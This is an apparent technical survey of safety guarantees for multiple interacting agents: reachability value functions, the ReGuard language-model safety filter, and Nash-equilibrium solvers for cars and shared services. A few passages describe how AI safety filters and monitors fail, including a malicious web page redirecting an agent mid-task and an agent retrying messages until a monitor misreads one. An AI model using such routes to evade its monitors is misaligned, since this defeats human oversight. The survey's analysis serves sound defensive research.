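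In *A Hybrid Framework for Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance*, Dhinakaran, Chen and colleagues (2017) extended any existing guarantee to cover one more vehicle. Their method treats one vehicle as an outsider while the others resolve their conflicts and broadcast their planned paths. It then computes where the outsider would conflict with two vehicles at once and checks whether the outsider can avoid those places until the others have finished. If no vehicle can play this role safely, one of them may have to leave, for example by changing altitude, and the method reserves enough space for it to do so. They tested the method in a simulation of four vehicles. The method depends on a safe way to leave, which some AI agents don't have. For example, an agent that stops halfway through a series of payments may do more harm than one that continues.

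Choi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train agents to avoid situations where several could come into conflict at once. If such a situation still arises, the system applies a two-agent safety filter to the most urgent pairs. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems similarly assume that no conflict involves more than two aircraft, and earlier traffic planning is supposed to ensure this. In tests with small drones and in simulated air-taxi traffic, Choi and colleagues' method reduced conflicts without much loss of efficiency. But the two-agent analysis assumes that both agents are trying to stay apart, and nothing guarantees that the learned policy will keep a third agent away.

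### Learning the value function

A neural network trained to approximate V doesn't need a separate entry for every combination of values, so it avoids the growth of the grid. Wang and colleagues recommend a grid for small systems with known equations, and learning for large ones. If designers know the equations of motion, they can train the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. If they can only run the system and observe it, as with most software, they can use reinforcement learning.

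Reinforcement learning needs a change to the equation. Leave the opponent out for simplicity, and write x′ for the state that follows x under the chosen action. The exact value satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of V(x′) }.

But so does a function that equals −100 everywhere, provided the margin l never falls that low. Training could settle on this useless answer and report no error. Researchers therefore discount the future. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train their network on

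Q(x, a) = (1 − γ) l(x′) + γ min{ l(x′), max over a′ of Q(x′, a′) }

where Q(x, a) is the value of taking action a in state x, and γ is slightly below 1. The constant −100 no longer satisfies the equation, because the first term always brings in some of the actual margin.

However, discounting gives distant failures too little weight. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure, when it drops to −1 and stays there. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value works out to be positive whenever the failure is about 70 or more steps away, so the state counts as safe even though failure is unavoidable. Raising γ towards 1 during training shrinks this error but makes training harder.

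The network has no built-in guarantee, so any certificate has to come from a separate check. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a method that searches for whole regions where the network violates the safety conditions, then retrains the network on them. This enlarged the region that the check could certify, and a certified network helped a real vehicle avoid obstacles. But the method has not yet been extended to high-dimensional states, where a learned value function is most needed.

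*From Global to Local* (2026) covers a larger case, with twelve state variables and an opponent, but its certificate is weaker. At each step, the checker takes the opponent's current state, lays out 468 possible positions for the agent and simulates 30 steps from each. A full grid over all twelve variables, with 100 points for each, would need 10²⁴ points. The certificate is a probability that covers a short period, and the checker has to renew it as the opponent moves. This probability also depends on the simulated opponent behaving like the real one.

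### A conversation as the state

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac propose a way to apply the same game to chatbots and other AI systems. One of their examples is a child who asks a chatbot how to prepare food in a microwave. The seemingly harmless instruction "Take a bowl" could lead the child to put a metal bowl in the microwave. By then the chatbot may have no chance to correct its advice, so it should specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

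To turn such a case into a game, they first define its state. The full state includes the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state, but neither player can see all of it. The game's state is therefore only the AI's internal representation, z. In a chatbot, z could be the list of numbers into which a language model encodes the conversation so far. z changes with each message and new observation.

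The next step is to define failure. The true failure set contains the situations, such as injury or financial ruin, in which a critical need of the person goes unmet. The AI often cannot observe these directly, so the game uses an *inferred failure set*, which contains the internal states in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred. The standards for this judgement can come from designers' rules, common sense learned in training, a user's explicit feedback (a severe allergy, for example), or needs inferred from the user's behaviour. A margin function l(z) measures how far the present state is from the inferred failure set.

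The other player's actions also need limits. For each z, a predictive model gives the set of actions the person might plausibly take. Designers can include everything a person could do, or only what they expect in context. They might, for instance, have a language model generate many possible replies.

Finally, the AI plays against an imaginary adversary that chooses the most harmful actions in the predicted set:

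V(z₀) = max over AI policies of min over human policies of ( the smallest l(z_t) over all times t ).

As with the drones, the safe set contains the states with V(z₀) ≥ 0, and a safety filter keeps the AI inside it. Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem that the filter will always keep z out of the inferred failure set if the starting state passes the check, the model of how z changes is correct, the person stays within the predicted set, and the monitor evaluates the fallback correctly.

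The one-step equation for computing V averages over what the AI will observe next, which weakens the guarantee for practical use. Suppose an action leads to a state with value 3 half the time and to one with value −1 the other half. The average is 1, so the action looks safe, even though failure can be forced from the second state. A strict guarantee would have to consider the worst observation as well as the worst human action.

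The proposal is a research plan and includes no test of the whole system. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that, for the foreseeable future, learned components will allow only statistical assurances, which do not rule out rare disasters.

### When the other player is also an AI

Replacing the human with another AI agent doesn't change the equations, but it makes the predicted set harder to justify. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that the set could exclude actions by which people knowingly harm themselves. That assumption is reasonable for someone protecting their own interests, but it gives no protection against another company's agent, which may lose nothing when somebody else's user is harmed.

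Past behaviour is also a poorer guide to what an agent will do next. A company can replace the model behind its agent overnight, and a malicious web page can give the agent new instructions in the middle of a task. Few people would have the patience to try thousands of messages, but an agent can keep trying until it finds one that the monitor misreads.

Software permissions can set firmer limits than any model of human behaviour. If a payment system refuses any purchase above $50, designers can include that limit in the predicted set, just as they would a motor's maximum thrust. But there is no similar limit on what the agent might persuade others to do.

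Failures may also be harder to notice when two agents negotiate on behalf of their users, because the people who would be harmed may not be present. In the human-AI game, the person whose needs matter takes part in the conversation and can object.

### A test with language models

Pandya and colleagues built a filter of this kind, called ReGuard, from a small language model with about a billion parameters. Most guardrails for language models either allow an output or block it. ReGuard also proposes a safer action when it intervenes, because refusing to act doesn't always prevent harm, for example when an agent is steering a moving car.

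In the main task, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. The model reads a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses whether to steer left, right or straight on. Each system steers the car throughout.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
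| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the filter that reads the true state, so the model had learned much of the safety value from text. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card, compared with one hour for that filter. The general-purpose models were not trained for the task, and newer ones may do better.

The team also used ReGuard to protect three other language models while they drove. For comparison, the team trained a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger. The cars reached the goal no more often with the monitor than without it. Adding a good recovery policy didn't help much either, because the monitor usually detected danger too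 late for the car to recover.

In the second task, a shopping agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. With only eight carts, a difference of two is weak evidence that training helped.

The third task is the closest to an interaction between AI agents. ReGuard gave driving advice to a second language model that played a human driver. When ReGuard stepped in only at moments it judged dangerous, the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The failure rate fell much less, from 67.8% to 57.1%, when the driver was told to follow only advice that seemed urgent. The instructions given to ReGuard included the correct steering action, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver to take that action.

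None of these tasks includes an adversary. ReGuard's value function assumes that the agent does its best while the world responds as usual, and the second language model in the driving task is part of that world. The researchers mention the worst-case version only in a footnote and say they offer no formal guarantee.

### Would the guarantee carry over?

A guarantee like the one for the drones requires the AI's representation to capture the danger. This is easy in the driving task, because the text lists the distance to every obstacle and road edge. In the microwave example, however, the conversation may never mention what the bowl is made of. If the representation misses the danger, the child can get hurt even though the theorem holds, because the theorem only guarantees that the AI stays out of states that the AI itself classifies as failures.

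Multiple agents can create dangers that don't appear in any single agent's conversation. Suppose two shopping agents share an account with $80 in it, and each has a filter that keeps its own cart below $50. Both filters can work as intended while the agents together spend more than $80. Neither agent's page shows the other's cart, so the state of each game omits their combined spending. A limit on the shared account would prevent overspending more reliably than a better filter on either agent.

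The predicted set must also contain whatever the other agent will do. The safest choice is to include every possible message, but then the adversary may be able to win from almost anywhere, and the filter would block nearly all useful work. Any narrower set relies on a forecast of how another company's software will behave. Searching the full set is also impossible. ReGuard's model has a vocabulary of 128,256 word pieces, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible messages of 50 pieces, and a learned adversary can try only a tiny fraction of them.

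Lastly, the learned value has to be correct, and ReGuard's results show that a good overall score can be misleading. On the driving task, its classification of states as safe or unsafe scored 0.99 out of 1 for agreement with the true-state filter. But a filter decides whether to intervene based on whether its recovery policy could still succeed after an action, and ReGuard flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimates how well that policy works.

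Testing after training can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but getting a low bound takes many runs. Even if ReGuard had succeeded with all eight carts, the formula behind the 688-run check described earlier would only bound its failure rate below 58%, at the same 99.9% confidence.

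## Nash equilibrium between agents with conflicting objectives

In the drone game, one value function was enough for both players because anything that raised the agent's guaranteed margin was a loss to the adversary. On the shared service, each agent minimizes its own objective, and one agent's gain need not be the other's loss. A general-sum game like this needs a separate value function for each player, and none of these functions can be computed without the others.

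### One value equation per player

Write V₁(x) for the cost that agent 1 still has to pay when the deviation is x and both agents follow their equilibrium policies from then on. Suppose agent 2 uses the policy u₂ = −k₂x. During a short time h, agent 1 pays (q x² + u₁²) h, and the deviation changes by (a x + u₁ − k₂x) h. By dynamic programming,

V₁(x) = min over u₁ of { (q x² + u₁²) h + V₁(x + (a x + u₁ − k₂x) h) }.

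As h shrinks, this becomes

0 = min over u₁ of { q x² + u₁² + V₁′(x) (a x + u₁ − k₂x) },

where V₁′ is the slope of V₁. Unlike the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, this one has no adversary choosing the most harmful u₂. Agent 1 takes agent 2's policy as a fact about the world. But that policy comes from agent 2's own value equation, which contains agent 1's policy in the same way, so the two equations have to be solved together.

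Since the costs are quadratic, try V₁(x) = p₁x². The expression in braces is then smallest at u₁ = −p₁x. So p₁ is agent 1's gain, and it is also agent 1's total cost starting from x = 1. Writing k₁ for it and dividing by x² gives

q + 2a k₁ − k₁² − 2k₁k₂ = 0

q + 2a k₂ − k₂² − 2k₁k₂ = 0.

Control theorists call these coupled Riccati equations. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) analyses this game for any number of agents, and its formulas give the gains and costs below.

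With a = 1 and q = 1, equal gains must satisfy 3k² − 2k − 1 = 0, so k = 1. (The other root, −1/3, would make the deviation grow.) This is the equilibrium that passed the earlier test, and each agent's cost from x = 1 is 1. The deviation decays at rate k₁ + k₂ − 1 = 1. No other equilibrium exists for these values, but if q is below 1 there are two more, and in each, one agent applies most of the control.

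Without the term 2k₁k₂, each equation would describe an agent controlling the service alone. Such an agent would use a gain of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the deviation would decay at rate 1.41. Adding a second agent with the same abilities makes the service recover more slowly, because the two gains add up to only 2.

Games quickly get harder to solve as the number of agents grows. Even with a single state variable, Başar and Zhu's method for N different agents requires computing the eigenvalues of a matrix with 2^N rows, which is over a million rows for 20 agents.

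### Why agents that can react correct less

Now suppose that the agents are open-loop, so each plans around the schedule it expects from the other. The equation for agent 1 becomes

q + 2a k₁ − k₁² − k₁k₂ = 0,

where k₁ is now the ratio of its planned push to the planned deviation. With a = q = 1, equal gains satisfy 2k² − 2k − 1 = 0, so k = 1.366 and the deviation decays at rate 1.732.

The only change is that the product k₁k₂ appears once instead of twice. The first k₁k₂ represents the correction agent 2 makes in any case, and the second represents the extra correction it makes if agent 1 leaves more of the deviation. An agent with a fixed schedule makes no extra correction, so the second term drops out.

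Suppose agent 1 eases off briefly, leaving the deviation 0.01 higher than planned. If agent 2 follows a schedule, the extra 0.01 grows to 0.2 within three units of time unless agent 1 removes it. If agent 2 instead reacts with a gain of 1, it pushes 0.01 harder, which cancels the growth and keeps the extra deviation at 0.01. Easing off therefore adds much less to agent 1's loss when agent 2 will respond. Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 1, so both ease off, and each ends up with a loss of 1 instead of the 0.827 it would have in the open-loop equilibrium.

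Both agents do worse when they can see more. Başar and Zhu point out that this can't happen in a team whose members share one cost function, or in a zero-sum game, but it can in games between these two extremes. They call the ratio of open-loop to feedback cost the *price of information*, which is 0.83 here. For a version of the game without natural growth, they show that this ratio approaches 0.71 as the number of identical agents rises.

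Both equilibria fall short of what the agents could achieve by minimising their combined cost,

J₁ + J₂ = ∫ (2q x² + u₁² + u₂²) dt.

The deviation counts twice in this sum because it enters both agents' costs. The best gains satisfy k² − a k − q = 0, so each agent uses a gain of 1.618, the deviation decays at rate 2.236, and each agent's cost is 0.809. The *price of anarchy* is the cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of this joint optimum. It is 1.24 for feedback agents and 1.02 for open-loop agents, so most of the feedback agents' loss comes from their reactions to each other.

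### What this does to safety

Adding random shocks to the load shows what a cost 24% above the best possible means for safety. The shocks are strong enough that, alone, they would give the deviation a standard deviation of about 1 over one unit of time. They add only a constant to each value equation, so the feedback and joint gains don't change. If the deviation decays at rate r, its long-run distribution is normal with variance 1/(2r), and a standard table gives the share of time it spends beyond any limit.

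The last column below uses a limit of 1.5, which is three quarters of the way to the breakdown at 2. (These percentages are plain arithmetic, like the other figures for the shared service.)

| How the agents choose | Gain of each | Decay rate | Cost to each | Time beyond 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Open-loop equilibrium, replanned constantly | 1.366 | 1.732 | 0.827 | 0.52% |
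| Joint optimum | 1.618 | 2.236 | 0.809 | 0.15% |
| One agent alone | 2.414 | 1.414 | 2.414 | 1.2% |

The open-loop agents are called "replanned" because every shock would grow without limit if they fixed their schedule at the start. If they compute a new schedule from the current deviation at every moment, they act as feedback agents with a gain of 1.366.

The feedback equilibrium is stable, since every deviation dies away. But even though no agent in this example makes a mistake or wishes anyone harm, the service spends 22 times as long beyond 1.5 as under the joint optimum, and almost three times as long as it would with a single agent in charge. It spends 0.47% of the time beyond the breakdown level of 2, compared with 0.0023% under the joint optimum, a factor of about 200. Rare large deviations are much more sensitive to the decay rate than the ordinary ones that make up most of the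 cost, so the price of anarchy is a poor measure of the loss of safety.

### Adding a shared safety constraint

Suppose the operator of the service adds a rule that the deviation may exceed 1.5 at most 1% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the two gains must then add up to at least 2.47. The smallest gain agent 1 may use therefore depends on the gain agent 2 chooses. If agent 2 uses a gain of 1, agent 1 must use at least 1.47.

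An equilibrium under such a rule is a *generalized Nash equilibrium*. Write sᵢ for the policy of player i, s₋ᵢ for the policies of all the others, and Ωᵢ(s₋ᵢ) for the policies that keep player i within the constraints when the others play s₋ᵢ. A combination s\* that satisfies the constraints is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

Jᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≤ Jᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*) for every sᵢ in Ωᵢ(s₋ᵢ\*).

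At a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by changing only its own policy within the constraints. Suppose each agent chooses only its gain and minimizes its average cost per unit of time. With gains of 1.24 each, the total is 2.47, and neither agent can lower its gain without violating the constraint. Each agent's cost is 0.86, down from 1 without the constraint, because the constraint forces both to do more of the correcting that each had been leaving to the other.

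Uneven splits can also be equilibria. Gains of 0.39 and 2.08 still add up to 2.47, and again neither agent can do better by changing its own gain. The first agent's cost is then 0.39 and the second's is 1.81. Every split between this one and its mirror image is a generalized Nash equilibrium too. These equilibria are all equally safe and differ only in how they divide the effort between the agents.

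The definition also assumes that the agents obey the constraint. At the even split, an agent that ignored it would lower its gain to 0.79, which would reduce the objective it minimizes from 0.86 to 0.79. The deviation would then spend about 3% of the time beyond 1.5. The agents have no reason within the equilibrium to respect the constraint, so the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as physics, a penalty or how the developers built the agents.

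### How a solver finds one

Most practical problems have too many variables to solve by hand, and most research on solvers concerns cars and robots. The usual starting point is a set of first-order conditions. For each player, form the *Lagrangian*

Lᵢ = Jᵢ + σᵢ c,

where c measures how far the players are from satisfying the shared constraint (in the example, 2.47 minus the sum of the gains) and σᵢ is a *multiplier*, a price that player i puts on each unit of violation. At an equilibrium, a small change in a player's own actions must leave its Lagrangian unchanged. The constraint must also hold, and the price must be zero if there is room to spare. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) gives the general version, which adds multipliers for each player's dynamics and private constraints. The solver then collects the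 conditions of all players into one large system of equations.

*PDO-Split* (2026) sorts existing solvers into two families. Solvers in the first start from a guess at every agent's path and approximate the game near those paths by a linear-quadratic game. They solve its coupled equations backwards in time, run the resulting policies forwards to get new paths, and repeat. The best-known is iLQGames, whose standard form has no hard constraints and penalizes collisions instead. Solvers in the second family apply Newton's method directly to the KKT conditions. They linearize the conditions at the current guess and use the solution of the linear system as the next guess.

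Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, describe a widely used solver of the second kind. It handles constraints with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a quadratic penalty to the price:

Lᵢ = Jᵢ + λ c + ½ ρ c².

The solver starts with λ = 0 and a modest penalty weight ρ. It solves for the players' best actions, raises λ by ρ times the remaining violation, multiplies ρ by ten and solves again. With the paper's settings, the solver takes three rounds for the shared service. The gains in those rounds are 1.14, 1.234 and 1.237, while λ rises from 0 to 0.257. A fixed penalty without λ would always leave some violation, because an agent responds to a penalty only while it is breaking the rule. A very large penalty shrinks the violation but slows the calculation. Le Cleac'h and colleagues saw this with iLQGames, which needed a penalty ten times as large at an intersection as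 on a merging ramp.

In tests on a three-car merge with 1,000 slightly different starting positions, ALGAMES found a solution in 99.5% of cases and took 0.11 seconds on average, about a third of the time iLQGames needed. In another test, a car had to join a crowded highway. A planner that treated the other cars' predicted paths as fixed found no gap and waited for everyone to pass in 85% of 100 simulations. With ALGAMES, the car merged between the others in 96%. This is a practical reason to model the other drivers as players, because a driver who assumes that nobody will make room may conclude that no safe move exists.

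### Who gives way

Le Cleac'h and colleagues also examined why shared constraints produce so many equilibria. When two cars must keep apart, the constraint adds one equation but two unknowns, because each car has its own multiplier. Each active constraint therefore leaves one unknown undetermined. In a three-car merge with 17 active constraints, they found 17 independent directions in which the solution could shift while remaining an equilibrium. Two of these directions accounted for most of the movement, and each favoured one car at the expense of the others.

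ALGAMES selects an equilibrium by starting both cars with the same multiplier and updating both multipliers in the same way. In this *normalized equilibrium*, a violation carries the same penalty for everyone, which Le Cleac'h and colleagues interpret as a kind of fairness. For the shared service, this equilibrium is the even split.

That interpretation depends on the units in which each agent measures its costs. If agent 2's developer doubles every number in its cost function, the agent's preferences stay the same, because the same option still has the lowest cost. But equal multipliers now select gains of 1.80 for agent 1 and 0.67 for agent 2. Units are easy to agree on for cars of the same make, but there is no obvious common unit for AI agents from competing companies, and a company that exaggerates its agent's costs would shift work onto the others.

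### Why the answer is usually only local

A solver that uses first-order conditions compares a plan only with slightly different plans. Merging ahead of another car and merging behind it may both be equilibria, but no series of small, collision-free changes turns one plan into the other, so which one the solver finds depends largely on its first guess. The solver may not find even a local equilibrium, because the conditions also hold at some points that are not equilibria, such as saddle points. For example, a car may stop directly in front of a round obstacle, with its goal straight behind the obstacle. A tiny step sideways along the edge brings the car no closer to the goal at first, so the slope is zero and the solver stops, even though the car would do better by continuing around the obstacle in either direction.

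*Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) adds a check for saddles. The solver tests whether each agent's cost curves upwards in every direction that the active constraints allow. If so, no agent can gain from a small change, and the solution is a local generalized Nash equilibrium. If not, the solver adds just enough artificial curvature to push the search away. The paper proves that this correction repels the search from saddles when the agents influence each other weakly, but not when they influence each other strongly.

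Zhang and Tsiotras simulated two to eight cars merging or crossing an intersection, with plans 20 time steps long. The eight-car problem has 960 variables and 2,880 constraints. Without the correction, the solver often stopped at points that failed the check, especially with more cars. With the correction and up to ten random first guesses, it found a certified solution to the merging problem in every trial with two to seven cars and in 98% of trials with eight. On a track with four miniature race cars, it typically planned in under 130 milliseconds. Zhang and Tsiotras expect this approach to be limited to moderate-sized groups because the number of collision constraints grows with the number of pairs. In a second paper, *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026), they describe real-time control of more than about four agents in a dynamic task as not yet achievable.

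A more direct check is to re-optimise one player's plan while holding the others fixed, and see whether that player's cost falls. If it does, the candidate is not an equilibrium. *CorleoneGame* (2026), a library of 25 games from biology with two to ten players, includes a candidate equilibrium for each game, and each candidate has passed such a test on a coarse and a fine time grid. The test can still miss a false equilibrium if the optimiser gets stuck in a local solution.

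All these solvers plan over a finite horizon, but safety usually has to hold indefinitely. The theory of infinite-horizon games with shared constraints is still limited. According to *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026), there is no general theory of when an open-loop generalized Nash equilibrium exists, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

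### Plans that ignore reactions

ALGAMES and Zhang and Tsiotras's solver both compute open-loop equilibria. In use, each car follows only the start of its plan before computing a new one. In *Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games*, Bhatt, Jia and Mehr (2022) acknowledge that open-loop and feedback equilibria can lead to different behaviour, but consider constant replanning a reasonable approximation for many path-planning purposes.

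On the shared service, constant replanning is a good approximation only if both agents use it. Two agents that replan constantly act with gains of 1.366 and are much safer than two that anticipate each other's reactions. But if agent 1 knows that agent 2 will respond with a gain of 1.366, its own best gain is only 0.70. With that choice, agent 1's cost falls from 0.83 to 0.70, agent 2's rises to 1.35, and the share of time beyond 1.5 rises from 0.52% back to 2.9%. The replanning agents are safer because each mistakenly believes the other will not react, and an agent without that belief can exploit one that has it.

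Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty*, compute feedback policies instead. Their game includes random shocks, so the safety constraint is stated as a probability, as in the 1% rule above. The method first replaces this constraint with a stricter one on the expected path, which is easier to handle. It then adds a penalty for violations, solves the coupled equations for the feedback equilibrium under that penalty, raises the penalty wherever the expected path breaks the constraint, and repeats. In simulations of three cars at an intersection, the total cost was lower than with a planner that treated the other cars as moving obstacles. The comparison favors the game planner, because it steered all three cars while the other planner steered only one.

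Ren and colleagues prove that the policies approach a generalized Nash equilibrium that meets the safety constraint, but they can't say how safe the policies are after any finite number of rounds. The proof also needs a technical assumption, which is easiest to satisfy if every agent can meet the constraint whatever the others do. They consider this condition too strong for their setting. It comes close to the worst-case claim about safe sets, so an agent that satisfied it would hardly need the equilibrium to stay safe.

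### Potential games

In some games, one function tracks every player's incentive. A game is a *potential game* if there is a function Π such that, whenever a single player changes its policy, the change in that player's cost equals the change in Π:

Jᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) = Π(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Π(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ).

At the minimum of Π, no player can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy, so the minimum is a Nash equilibrium. The solver therefore handles one ordinary optimisation problem instead of several coupled ones.

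The open-loop version of the shared service is a potential game, with

Π = ∫ (q x² + u₁² + u₂²) dt.

If agent 1 changes its schedule, the deviation and agent 1's own effort change, but agent 2's effort stays as planned. Agent 1's cost and the potential Π therefore change by the same amount. Minimising Π gives gains of 1.366, the open-loop equilibrium found above. This equilibrium falls short of the joint optimum because Π includes the deviation only once, while the combined cost includes it twice, once for each agent.

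Bhatt and colleagues identified a common kind of constrained game that has a potential. Each agent's cost, such as its distance from its goal and the energy it uses, must depend only on its own state and actions, and the agents must affect each other only through shared constraints such as keeping apart. The sum of the agents' costs is then a potential. When four simulated robots had to swap corners of a square without colliding, minimising this sum took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 577 milliseconds for ALGAMES.

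In such a game, the combination of plans with the lowest total cost is an equilibrium. Other equilibria can have a higher total cost, and the choice of units also affects which equilibrium minimises the total. If the designers count one robot's costs double, minimising the new sum still gives a generalized Nash equilibrium, but the other robots yield more.

The shortcut mostly fails for agents that react to each other. On the shared service, if agent 1 lowers its gain, agent 2 faces larger deviations and uses more control effort. Π would include that extra effort, but agent 1's cost function would not. In *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games*, Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues (2023) studied a discrete-time version of the game with two agents and a fixed number of steps. They proved that if both agents react to the full state, a potential exists only when their cost functions are identical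 at every step except the first, which leaves almost no conflict to model. Two earlier papers had claimed otherwise. Hosseinirad and colleagues also found a larger class of potential games among agents with separate dynamics that respond only to their own state, such as vehicles keeping a formation. But such an agent can't respond when another leaves its planned path.

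## What an equilibrium does and does not guarantee about safety

Suppose a designer computes a Nash equilibrium for a group of agents, simulates it, and finds that the state never enters the failure set. The designer can conclude that the real agents will stay safe only if five things are true:

1. The agents' real objectives match the ones in the model.
2. The computed policies are a true equilibrium.
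3. All the agents play the same equilibrium.
4. The equilibrium avoids the failure set under real conditions.
5. No agent departs from its policy, either by mistake or together with others.

The shared service is a better test of these premises if deviations grow faster. Take a = 2 instead of 1 and keep q = 1. A deviation now doubles every 0.35 units of time if nobody acts, and the two gains must add up to more than 2 to shrink it. The coupled equations now have three solutions that keep the service stable. Both agents can use a gain of 1.549, or one can use 3.732 while the other uses 0.268. As before, each agent's cost from x = 1 equals its gain. (These figures are again plain arithmetic.)

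The unequal solutions are equilibria because each gain is the best reply to the other. If agent 2 uses 0.268, the deviation still grows at rate 1.732 before agent 1 acts, and agent 1's best reply is 3.732. If agent 1 uses 3.732, the deviation shrinks without agent 2's help, so agent 2's best reply is only 0.268. Unequal equilibria exist whenever a² is greater than q, that is, when the deviation grows quickly relative to the penalty it imposes on the agents.

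### When the model has the wrong objectives

Game-theoretic planners usually take the other agents' objectives as known. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, call this a serious drawback. The danger is greatest when the planner relies on another agent to avoid a collision and that agent does not intend to. A planner that always takes responsibility for avoiding collisions is safer but may never merge into dense traffic.

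On the shared service, suppose agent 1 uses the gain of 1.549 because it believes that agent 2 is penalized for the deviation just as agent 1 is. If agent 2's developer penalized it only for its own effort, its best policy would be to do nothing, and the deviation would grow at rate 0.451. Even a tiny penalty on the deviation would prevent this, because agent 2's total penalty would grow without limit if the deviation grew forever. With q = 0.01, agent 2 would use a gain of 0.914, and the deviation would shrink at rate 0.462. But with the random shocks described earlier, the load would spend 5.4% of the time beyond the breakdown level of 2, compared with 0.3% if agent 2 had the objective that agent 1 assumes.

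Laine and colleagues let the planner consider several hypotheses about another car's objective at once. For each hypothesis, they add a copy of that car to the game and make the copy responsible for avoiding the planner's car. They also add the copy's cost, multiplied by p/(1 − p), to the planner's own cost, where p is the probability of the hypothesis. At p = 0.99 the weight is 99, so the planner keeps clear of the copy's path. At p = 0.01 the weight is about 0.01, so the planner almost ignores the copy. A fast car approaching a slow one therefore gives way if the slow car is likely to change lanes and passes at nearly full speed if it is not.

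Weighting possible objectives by their probability is more realistic than assuming a single objective, but the weight given to a lane change by the slow car depends on how likely it is, not on how bad a crash would be. If the slow car does change lanes, which has a 1% probability, safety depends on its driver noticing the fast car in time. The method also helps only if the true objective is among the hypotheses.

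### When the computed solution is not an equilibrium

Most solvers find only local equilibria. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one car follows another through a narrow passage. A local solver can miss the equilibrium in which the rear car overtakes. If the front car relies on the local solver's answer and the rear car has a better planner, the front car may be unprepared to be overtaken.

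Their own method, GTNS, searches for a global equilibrium. It divides each robot's possible motions into one-second pieces and links them in a graph. An outer search builds up joint paths for all the robots, and an inner search checks whether any robot could find a lower-cost path while the others keep to theirs. If so, GTNS discards the joint path. It can do this before the path is complete because the first part of an equilibrium path must itself be an equilibrium. Engle and colleagues prove that GTNS finds the equilibrium in the graph that minimizes the overall cost the user specifies. Problems with two robots took at most a few seconds, while some with three took several minutes.

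However, the check is narrower than the usual definition of equilibrium. The inner search considers only alternatives that reach the same final state in the same number of steps, so a robot can pass even if it would do better by ending up somewhere else. The graph also leaves out most of the motions a real robot could make.

### When agents play different equilibria

Even if everyone has the right model and a perfect solver, the agents have to settle on the same equilibrium. According to *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026), the standard argument for expecting equilibrium play comes from Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) and requires players to know that the others are rational and to know their beliefs. The 2026 paper removes this requirement, but only for zero-sum games. On the shared service, two rational agents can still hold different beliefs about which of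 them will do the work.

The table shows what happens to the deviation for every combination of the three equilibrium gains.

| | Agent 2 uses 0.268 | Agent 2 uses 1.549 | Agent 2 uses 3.732 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses 0.268** | grows at 1.464 | grows at 0.183 | shrinks at 2 |
| **Agent 1 uses 1.549** | grows at 0.183 | shrinks at 1.097 | shrinks at 3.281 |
| **Agent 1 uses 3.732** | shrinks at 2 | shrinks at 3.281 | shrinks at 5.464 |

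In three of the nine combinations, the deviation keeps growing even though each agent is following a policy from some equilibrium. The worst case occurs when each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that is best for it, where the other agent does the work. Both agents then use 0.268, and a deviation of 0.1 reaches the breakdown level after about 2 units of time.

The opposite mismatch does no harm. If each agent expects to do most of the work, both use 3.732 and the deviation disappears quickly. Each agent's cost is then 1.366, which is less than the 1.549 at the equilibrium where they share the work equally.

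Engle and colleagues tested mismatches with simulated cars. They first had the cars follow fixed paths from different equilibria, and the cars collided in the majority of cases. Next they let every car observe the others' positions and compute a new equilibrium at each step, always choosing the one that was best for itself. The cars collided in almost all scenarios, including these two:

- **Overtaking:** a fast car wants to pass a slower one by using the lane of an oncoming car.
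- **Merging:** a car wants to cross one occupied lane of a three-lane highway to reach another.

The exceptions were simple situations, such as two cars that started far apart on a racetrack. Engle and colleagues give no exact counts, and purely selfish selection is a harsh test, but the experiment shows that frequent replanning can't be relied on to fix a mismatch. In the shared service, for example, the equilibrium gains don't depend on the size of the deviation, so an agent that recomputes its favourite equilibrium gets the same gain, 0.268, however large the deviation has become.

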